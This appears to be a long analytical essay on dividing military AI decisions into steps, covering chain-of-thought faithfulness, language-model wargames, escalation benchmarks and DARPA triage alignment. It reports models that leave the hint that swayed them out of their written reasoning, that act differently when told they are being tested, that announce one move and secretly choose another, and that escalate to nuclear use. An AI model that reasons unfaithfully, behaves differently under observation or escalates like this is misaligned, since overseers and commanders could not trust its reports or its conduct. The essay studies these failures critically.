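In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton gives a general reason to expect breakdowns designed by people to do worse than learned ones. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding into machines, which helps at first but later holds the machines back. As computing gets cheaper, methods based on search and learning can use more of it and improve, while built-in knowledge stays the same and tends to complicate those methods. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand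 the game.

The drone experiment supports Sutton, and Falco's head-on shots are the kind of discovery he had in mind. But Sutton's argument is about the long run, and he accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term. An engineer with a deadline and a fixed budget may care only about the short term.

Learning on this scale also needs a lot of practice with reliable feedback. Falco could get that because a simulator can calculate who won a dogfight. There is no comparable supply of real searches for disguised trucks. Engineers could simulate them, but they would have to decide how the enemy disguises a truck, and the aircraft might learn to detect only the disguises they had thought of. The engineers' assumptions would then limit the aircraft even if nobody had designed its steps.

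Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", not to dividing problems as such. He helped to develop one of the standard methods of hierarchical reinforcement learning, and a machine that discovered its own subtasks would be consistent with his view.

Engineers who favour human-designed parts can reply that people must also be able to test, certify and repair the machine, however often it wins. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the split between planning and control is popular partly because people can interpret what each part produces. Lockheed's agent shows how repair might work. If an opponent kept causing it to crash into the ground, the researchers took this as a sign that it needed a part with better low-altitude tactics. They could add one without retraining the others, although the selector would have to learn when to use it.

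The same agent also shows why testing the parts is not enough. Each style had learned to stay above the minimum altitude. The researchers still had to penalise the selector for flying low, because it could learn to switch between these styles in ways that brought the aircraft down too far. With three styles and ten choices a second, there are

3¹⁰ = 59,049

possible sequences in a single second of flight. Approving each style separately would leave nearly all of this behaviour untested.

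Dividing the agent also did not protect it from small numerical differences between processors. On a different type of graphics processor, the same networks gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Over thousands of control commands, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The researchers dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places in the networks' inputs and outputs.

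The engineers' reply is strongest when a part can do its job whatever the rest of the machine does. Bennet (2026) writes in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* that the X-62A follows an AI's commands only "within user limits". On the F-16s DARPA is now using, a pilot can take back control with a switch. Similarly, engineers could give the search aircraft a separate program that blocks any descent below 300 metres near the river. They could test this program against every kind of command without understanding the learned policy that produces those commands.

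An altitude limit can't catch a mistaken identification. For that, engineers might want a separate identification stage, even if a single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would fly the aircraft better. They could test the separate stage on thousands of known vehicles and measure how often it was wrong. If the single network flew the aircraft past the truck, they would find it much harder to tell whether it had failed to recognise a threat or had recognised one and continued the search.

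## Do language models reason better when they follow a human order of steps?

An engineer can ask a large language model for stages in plain English instead of training a separate network for each one. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. If the model writes that the vehicle is probably a farm truck, that sentence becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers have since trained many models to do this without being asked.

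The simplest way to impose an order of steps is to put it in the prompt, for example by telling the model to describe the scene, list possible explanations and then choose an action. However, the model may not follow the instruction. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to give only the final answer and never to show any working, but the models still answered at length about a third of the time.

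A surrounding program gives firmer control because it calls the model separately for each step and sets the input to each call. The call that plans the flight might receive only "unidentified vehicle, 18 minutes from the bridge".

### Comparing people and models on the same problems

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from research on human thinking and looked for them in the reasoning of people and models.

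| Group | Elements | One of them | In the search case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence | Not treating the truck as both armed and harmless |
| Control over one's own thinking | 5 | Self-awareness | Realising that you don't know this type of vehicle |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | Causal organisation | The truck matters because it could attack the column |
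| Operations | 12 | Selective attention | Studying the covered load and ignoring the paint |

They collected about 192,000 traces from 18 models, where a trace is a written record of one attempt at a problem. One of the 18 "models" is a curated set of 18,000 traces about images that other models had helped to refine. They also collected 1,346 traces from 236 people thinking aloud on a set of 30 problems, and had 15 of the models attempt the same problems.

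GPT-4.1 labelled the traces. For each element, it marked the passages where the element appeared and scored the trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The researchers developed its instructions using a small set of human traces that two people had scored. Longer traces contain more of almost everything, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

They then turned each trace into a graph by linking its marked passages. They labeled a link "next" if one passage came directly after another, "contains" if at least 80% of one passage lay inside another, and "parallel" if two passages covered nearly the same text.

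To summarise many graphs, the researchers built a chain of up to seven elements. For the typical order, they started with the element that most often came first and kept following the most common link. For the successful order, they followed the links most strongly associated with correct answers, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[ p(link and correct) / (p(link) × p(correct)) ] / −ln p(link and correct)

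The score is 0 if the link has no association with success and 1 if the two always occur together. If 40% of traces contain a link, half of all traces are correct, and 30% are correct and contain the link, the score is ln(1.5) / −ln(0.3), or about 0.34. Because the researchers assembled the chain one link at a time, there may be no trace that follows the whole chain.

### Confident starts and coherent mistakes

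Models used every element that people did, but often at a different point. They most often began with forward chaining, reasoning from the known facts towards an answer. It came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on problems that required a diagnosis and a remedy. The successful order for both kinds of problem began with selective attention. In the search case, a typical trace might start by calculating when the truck will reach the bridge, whereas a successful one would first identify which details matter.

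This doesn't hold for every problem. On story problems, such as a short narrative question about distance and speed, the order that worked for both people and models began with forward chaining. This is unsurprising, since such problems usually state the relevant information.

People's wrong answers were also easier to spot than models'. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their wrong ones, while models averaged 1.94 in correct traces and about 1.77 in wrong ones. People who were going wrong sometimes said that they were bad at this type of problem. Missing checks were a better warning sign in models, whose average score for verifying steps was 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in wrong ones.

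Models also checked their work less on case analyses, the problems that most resemble the truck, which have unclear goals and several interested parties. The models' verification score was 0.76 lower on case analyses than on story problems, while people's was 0.16 lower. Li and colleagues connect this to training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The contrast in coherence may be partly an artefact of the scoring. GPT-4.1 scored the coherence of each trace and also judged whether its answer was correct. For open-ended problems, it judged correctness by comparing the answer with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people were speaking, so a rambling but sensible answer could have scored lower for coherence and been judged wrong. GPT-4.1 judged 836 of the human attempts wrong and 507 correct.

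### Turning successful traces into instructions

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the successful order of steps for each of 11 problem types as instructions. The instructions for dilemmas, the longest at 1,215 words, call for isolating the competing values and constraints, then generating and organising possible responses, then examining the decisive details while checking for contradictions. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted 50 problems of each type with and without the instructions.

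For the five strongest models, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3% overall. The gain varied greatly by type:

| Problem type | Change in accuracy for the five strongest models (points) |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas | +18.8 |
| Case analysis | +8.4 |
| Troubleshooting | +5.2 |
| Diagnosis and remedy | +4.4 |
| Design | +2.0 |
| Choosing from a set of options | −0.8 |
| Logic puzzles | −4.0 |

On ill-structured problems (dilemmas, case analysis and design), these models gained an average of 9.7 points. Without dilemmas, the average would be 5.2, slightly less than the 5.9 points they gained on well-structured problems. The middle five models barely changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points overall. Li and colleagues suggest that following a long plan while solving a problem is itself demanding.

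The aircraft has to choose from a set of options, and guidance made no clear difference on tasks of that kind. But its choice between the pilot and the column is also a dilemma, so it is hard to say which result applies.

The guidance came from what had worked for models. It resembles good human reasoning, since the successful orders of people and models shared five of their seven elements on the 30 problems both attempted. But most human attempts failed, so copying the average person's steps might well have made the models worse.

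The test also can't show that the order mattered. Li and colleagues compared guided models only with unguided ones, and a model told to identify the affected parties and irreversible consequences might do better in whatever order it considers them. Giving models the same instructions with the phases shuffled would settle this. For the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the reference answers, so guided models may have covered more of the points in the reference answers without reaching better judgements.

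### Filling in a decision table

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, chose their steps in advance, based on a view of how people decide rationally. The model lists the options and their relevant attributes, weights the attributes and drops the unimportant ones, sets up a formula, and then picks the option with the highest score and explains the choice. The score of option *i* is

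score(*i*) = Σ w(*i*, *j*) × r(*i*, *j*)

where *r* rates the option on attribute *j* and *w* is the attribute's weight. With invented numbers, and the same weights for both options, the aircraft's table might be:

| | Weight | Look closer | Warn the operator and keep searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the column | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Saves search time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Suits the truck's colour | 0.1 | dropped | dropped |
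| Score | | 0.84 | 1.02 |

The aircraft sends the warning. It would take the closer look instead if the weight on search time were below about 0.34. The earlier methods from cognitive engineering relied on someone to supply this weight, but here the language model makes it up. An operator can at least see the weight and object to it.

With GPT-4o, DecisionFlow was right in 79.3% of 200 medical triage cases, compared with 69.3% for the best alternative prompt. It scored 76.7% against 56.7% on choosing which fruit to plant, and 64.7% against 34.2% on choosing a stock.

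The last two results are weaker than they look. The farming test had 120 problems, one for every set of two or more fruits from a list of seven. A model that could only recognise the best fruit would get 63 right, so the test is close to a single question about how to rank seven fruits. The stock test also had 120 problems, each with two to seven options. Random guessing would score about 30% on problems like these, so the best alternative, at 34.2%, was only slightly better than chance.

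Three people checked 80 cases step by step and found the most mistakes in weighting and filtering. In one case, the model calculated scores of 1.26 and 1.17 and then chose the option with 1.17. An ordinary program could have compared the two numbers correctly. In another case, the first step left out that a patient was already prepared for surgery. The later steps worked from the extracted table, so they could not take this into account.

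### Steps smaller than a person would use

Other engineers divide tasks much more finely than people do. If a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, it completes *s* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ˢ. At 99.9% per step, that is 37% for a thousand steps and practically zero for a million. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found this kind of decline in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations it tested.

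Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, overcame it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move, and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If the model can give only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

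1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. The program also discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

This success did not come from human-like steps. Meyerson and colleagues argue against giving agents human-level roles, and each of their agents only had to move one disc. The prompt also included the winning strategy, so the agents never had to decide what to do.

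Voting fails when the model is usually wrong about a particular step. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to about 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, which involves swapping two rows of counters. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. When o4-mini worked out each move in isolation, it failed on puzzles with more than 11 counters a side. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions whenever votes disagreed, which helped it detect moves that caused problems later. With this change, it could solve the puzzle with 13 counters a side, which takes 195 moves.

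*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls splitting up long tasks the most effective way to make agents reliable, but its calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. The painted red cross breaks that assumption because it could cause the same model to make the same error in every vote.

### Do stronger models still gain?

A strong model that gains little from a request to reason step by step may still depend on written steps, because it may write them without being asked. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, scored only 2.7 points higher on competition mathematics with chain-of-thought prompting than when asked simply for the answer. But it had written out its reasoning on most questions in both cases. When the researchers began the answer for the model and cut off its output after a few words, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 16.0 points.

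The same ambiguity affects *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), which concludes that such prompting matters less as models learn to reason unprompted. It also tested only small models on a single mathematics test.

Neither result shows whether a particular order helps. The task in *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) comes closest to the aircraft's problem, because the models had to decide what to find out next. Each model had five simulated experiments to identify which of 20 chemical mechanisms was at work. The researchers divided good planning into four parts: updating beliefs, finding where the remaining explanations differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting what each explanation implies. Weaker models often managed the first two but not the last two. In the search case, the equivalent failure would be recognising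 that the truck could be a farm vehicle or a rocket launcher, but not working out which view would distinguish the two.

Telling nine models to follow the four steps improved their written predictions. It did not clearly improve their success at identifying the mechanism. The changes ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. A program that simulated all 20 mechanisms before choosing each experiment did better than the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

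An imposed order can also do harm. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the same required format may make no difference to a strong model and severely impair a weaker one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles. Its developers tried making models identify the objects, then describe the transformation, then apply it, but dropped this template because models filled it in neatly and got the wrong answer. Attempts that shared a template also tended to share mistakes, which makes voting between them less useful.

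A good order of steps can work less well when the rest of the prompt conflicts with it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a sequence of steps that worked by itself did worse inside a longer prompt that asked for the conclusion first. If a commander wants the conclusion first, a program can move it to the top after the model has finished.

Developers of the newest models expect some imposed steps to become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the programs around a model are built on assumptions about what it can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, the company had added a workaround because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early. besthub.dev's *How Anthropic Advances Agent Development* reports that with Claude Opus 4.6 the company stopped dividing software projects into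 short stages, but kept a separate planner and a separate evaluator that looks for faults. This is one company's experience with software, but it suggests that independent checking may remain useful for longer than a fixed sequence of steps.

### Are the written steps the real ones?

An operator who reads the aircraft's reasoning needs to know whether that reasoning produced the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Similarly, a note in the mission log reading "probably one of ours" might sway the aircraft's decision, while its written reasoning covers only the truck's size and speed. The models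 tested are old now, but the experiment shows that a plausible chain of steps can leave out the factor that determined the decision.

However, Ariel and colleagues found that writing out steps clearly helped models on mathematics questions where they had written long answers despite a request for the answer alone. Models got 46.9% of these right with chain-of-thought prompting and 17.7% when they had no room to reason. The steps were probably unnecessary for many of the questions that models could answer either way. On those questions, the steps could be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be most informative on problems that are too hard to solve without it.

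Tamera Lanham and colleagues used a more direct test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. It often did on some tasks and rarely did on others. Li and colleagues propose applying this idea to individual elements of the reasoning, for example by reversing the result of a check. An engineer could change "rocket launcher" to "farm truck" in the aircraft's reasoning and see whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on that line, and an operator who corrects it won't change the plan.

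Using separate calls for each step can make part of the record reliable by design. If the planning call receives only the label "rocket launcher", its plan can't depend on the log entry. But the call that chose the label may have read the log, so its explanation for that choice needs the same test.

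## How do language models perform as military planners and commanders in wargames?

A military headquarters divides a decision among people as well as into steps. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven steps in the military decision-making process, the method that staffs use when they have time to plan. Suppose that the headquarters behind the search aircraft has to bring the pilot home:

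1. Receipt of mission: an order arrives to recover the pilot by morning.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order requires, what forces are available and what nobody knows yet, such as who is driving the truck.
3. Course of action development: the staff drafts several plans, perhaps a helicopter now or a patrol on foot after dark.
4. Course of action analysis, or wargaming: officers talk each plan through against the enemy's likely responses.
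5. Comparison: they set the plans side by side.
6. Approval: the commander chooses one.
7. Orders production: the staff writes instructions for the units involved.

Specialised sections share this work. In American and NATO headquarters, section 2 handles intelligence, section 3 current operations and section 4 logistics. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, trace the arrangement to French Revolutionary reforms that Napoleon built on and to the nineteenth-century Prussian general staff.

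Armies divide planning because no officer can read every report, an expert on fuel supply is rarely an expert on enemy radar, and a commander needs to know who made each estimate. Not all of these reasons apply to a machine.

Limited attention matters less for language models, which can read a thousand reports in the time an officer takes to read one, but it still matters somewhat. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that models in US Army War College experiments were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering material that no longer fitted in their input. The system it names ran GPT-4o, which is now old.

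Specialisation hardly applies if one model plays every officer. An engineer can give the "logistics" and "intelligence" copies different documents and instructions, but both have the same training. If one mistakes a military truck for a farm vehicle, the other probably will too.

The accountability argument for separate steps still applies in full, because a commander has to answer for the plan and separate steps can be inspected. Officers also learn about a problem by planning for it. A staff that has argued over the helicopter plan for an hour will know what to change if the weather turns. Jensen and Strohmeyer accept that handing planning to machines puts this learning at risk.

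### Whole plans in seconds

An early system, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), made little use of the division. It gave GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and short extracts from military doctrine. The model wrote a complete plan within seconds, and a commander could then ask for changes in plain English.

The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. For each version of the system, the model wrote five plans and the researchers ran each one ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement-learning programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4%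 lower than that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

This achievement is smaller than it sounds. The feedback contained much of the plan, including which units should attack the enemy aircraft and which should head for the artillery. The enemy ground units drove to fixed positions and waited. Because the game is mostly deterministic, fifty runs of five plans are closer to five independent tests than to fifty.

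The scoring also hid a weakness. A unit earned 10 points for crossing a bridge and 10 for each enemy it destroyed, and its loss cost 10. A tank that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then lost therefore scored

10 + 10 − 10 = 10

which is the same as a tank that crossed safely and did nothing else. The model's plans lost more friendly units than the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end, while the expert could react throughout.

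*WARBENCH* (2026) warns that judging plans by enemy losses or captured ground can reward needless attrition, and argues for testing whether models respect legal and ethical limits. *MA-Bench* (2026) criticizes the COA-GPT test for not checking whether the plans were correct under military doctrine. It gives no credit for fluent prose in its own grading, which seems wise because a model can make a bad plan sound good.

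Later designers put steps back in, though not always the army's steps. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) follows the staff process and demands the most precision from mission analysis, because a mistake there spoils every plan that follows. *IFPV* (2026) instead divides the work among a Pathfinder, which finds the places units can reach; an Analyst, which assesses what they would gain there; a Planner, which shares out resources; and a Validator, which checks whether the plan is sound. It divides the work because a single model asked for a whole plan tends to produce rough routes, clashing actions and impossible demands on resources. Its stages are therefore designed around the weaknesses of language models rather than the limits of officers that shape the staff process.

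### The Air Force's planning trials

The strongest results for machine planning come from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets about 400 times faster than human staff did, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked.

The third, in Las Vegas in September 2025, went much better. According to Nellis Air Force Base, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took under a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best ones were viable. If failures are independent, the chance that ten such plans include at least one bad one is

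1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

so somebody still has to check them. For ten human plans with a 48% success rate, a bad one would be almost certain.

The gap may be smaller elsewhere. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the comparison uses the best of several tools, and that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario. The human planners therefore had few familiar cases to recognise. The tools, some of which may not have been language models, also worked on the middle of the staff process, fitting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing together for a problem that somebody had already defined.

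The Air Force has continued the series. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a later two-week trial in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew working alongside software developers.

### New staffs built around agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer's study, for the Washington think tank CSIS, asks what a headquarters should look like if AI agents do most of the drafting. They compare three designs:

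- The Networked Staff keeps the existing functions and gives each one an AI agent, so an intelligence agent passes its findings to a fires agent, and officers review the results.
- The Relational Staff has several clusters of agents, each of which writes a whole plan. The commander sets them different tasks and judges between the results.
- The Adaptive Staff follows the planning process itself. Officers work with a planning agent, and other agents adjust its drafts as supplies, readiness or enemy movements change.

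*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* ranks the Adaptive Staff first, but no staff planned an operation under any of the three designs. The researchers had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assess how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, missile campaign or landing, and discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten officers each. They call the results illustrative. A language model's assessment of a staff design is weak evidence of how the staff would perform, and using three models helps only a little if they learned from similar texts. According to CSIS's page for the study, the Pentagon's AI office funded it and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company whose platform the researchers used.

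The Relational Staff takes advantage of a machine's speed, since no human headquarters could write five full plans in a minute. But five clusters built on one model might all make the same mistake, such as treating a dangerous truck as harmless.

### The same crisis for experts and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct comparison with people. In its wargame, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team of six advisers. The researchers ran 80 games for each setup.

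| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from people in how often teams chose them | | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of aggression in move two after aggression in move one | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models broadly agreed with the experts when every action is weighted equally. This agreement is in aggregate, like the match between officers and RPDAgent, Sokolowski's earlier simulated commander, and 48 human teams are too few to rule out differences. The most capable of the three models matched people on the fewest actions.

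Some of the differences would worry a commander. The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding these instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but they did not open fire more often.

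The simulated discussions were also poor. The advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers asked them to disagree more. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the decisions. These results weaken the case for designs that rely on one model to supply the arguments of a whole staff. Longer discussions made the choices more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression. They also led all three models to choose more actions in total, which took them further from the experts.

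These models are long out of date, and newer ones may be better at generating both sides of an argument. The study is still valuable because it had human players, which most later experiments do not.

### How readily do models escalate?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five models made decisions for rival countries in a simulated world. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models.

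How often models threaten or use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the question. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model used the weapons less than 2% of the time. The average combined rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

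The models often disagreed with themselves. All five answers were the same for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The 43% figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its favourite answer 85% of the time would give it five times running only

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

of the time. But a commander who asks once has no way of knowing whether the answer is the favourite. Consistency is no guarantee of caution either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the most consistent model in these scenarios and the one that chose nuclear use most often.

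The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of an escalating conflict and had them choose only the last move. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crisis games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

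At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made a less extreme choice that the game's random accidents escalated to all-out war. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for making a concession.

It is hard to square 95% of games with less than 2% of answers, but part of the gap is arithmetic. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, which makes roughly 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

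1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The models and the setup presumably account for the rest. Payne's players were fighting over territory, and the briefings pushed them to act. Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing the "instruction" that the opportunity might not come again.

Deadlines seem to have mattered most. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every timed game. Because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be restrained.

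A single sentence in the prompt can also have a large effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. Half of the prompts began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model was less willing when it was included.

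The models' apparent priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. The weight on civilians did not clearly increase overall. If the search aircraft behaved the same way, its priorities could match the commander's when it was told it was being tested but not on an ordinary mission.

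### Who decides what the problem is?

A wargame gives its players a problem, a set of rules and usually a list of options, whereas real commanders may have to work out from a few contradictory reports what kind of problem they face. Ogîgău-Neamțiu argues that the staff process suits situations where planners can estimate the odds, and that deception makes those estimates less reliable. A capable enemy learns which patterns its opponent looks for and breaks them.

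Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2024) that command depends on abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation from incomplete evidence, while current AI works by induction, generalising from past data. Wilcox and Metcalf agree, citing an Army War College exercise in which students had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The AI system never suggested that Taiwan might be relevant.

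The model's failure to consider Taiwan doesn't show that language models are incapable of abduction, any more than the students' same oversight shows that humans are. It took an experienced facilitator to notice the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal.

Recent models do produce new explanations and options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers and wrote their own proposals. Most of these combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, so the models were adapting the given options more than rethinking the problem. In one of Payne's games, Gemini suggested that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but forecast only a threat. This forecast was close, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and an accident turned it into all-out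 war, though Payne counts the forecast as a failure.

A different game provides better evidence of a weakness. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced, and on the last turn Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. GPT-5.2 may not have planned the surprise, but an enemy could create such a pattern on purpose. Human experts who rely on recognition are vulnerable to the same trick, and because the game had no human players, it can't show whether they would have done better than Gemini.

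Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) holds up better against the new results. They argue that as AI makes predictions easier to produce, good data and human judgement about what matters become more valuable, because someone has to decide what the predictions are for. The third DASH trial fits this account, since people had set the problem and the machines excelled at solving it.

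A language model will make its own judgement if nobody supplies one, as happened in every answer in Chupilkin's experiment. But a single sentence about testing changed which consideration came first. People's priorities also shift with the wording of a question, and giving Chupilkin's 32 scenarios to a group of officers would show whether theirs shift as much as the model's.

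## Do people trust a machine more when it shares their priorities?

In 2022 DARPA asked researchers for software that could make life-and-death decisions without human supervision in situations where experts disagree. The programme, In the Moment, started with battlefield triage, which means sorting casualties when there are too few medics to treat everyone at once. Its goal is a priority match, meaning that the machine should weigh patients as a particular medic or group of medics would, whatever steps it uses to do so.

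DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, assumes that people will delegate more willingly to a machine that shares their priorities. Engineers usually build trust in a machine by scoring it against right answers, but they can't do that when experts disagree on what the right answers are.

### The case for adjustable priorities

DARPA contrasts triage with driving. Developers can fix a self-driving car's attitude to risk in advance because the rules of the road rarely change, but a unit's rules of engagement and its commander's intentions can change during a mission. The call gives two examples of how the military might use adjustable software. Soldiers with little medical training could carry a program modelled on a group of experienced medics. A hospital commander, who would have to answer for the program's decisions, could adjust it to her own priorities beforehand.

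The best argument for deliberately setting a machine's priorities is that a machine left alone isn't neutral. An unadjusted language model still treats one patient before another. People can at least object to an explicit setting, and the In the Moment program tries to base that setting on what people choose.

But disagreement among experts doesn't make every answer acceptable. Two surgeons may disagree about whether to treat one badly hurt patient or three with lighter wounds, and both would be appalled if all four were left waiting.

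### From a medic's choices to a profile

The researchers measure priorities with probes, which are questions that force a choice. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated presentation of the programme's results, use four attributes:

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | The medic gives less priority to patients who are to blame for what happened |
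| Affiliation focus | The medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | The medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | The medic looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

The last of these is close to the search aircraft's choice between the truck and the rest of the valley.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would test merit focus. A bomber is bleeding massively from the abdomen, and one of his victims is bleeding moderately from the arm. A medic who treats the victim first, despite the lighter wound, puts a lot of weight on blame.

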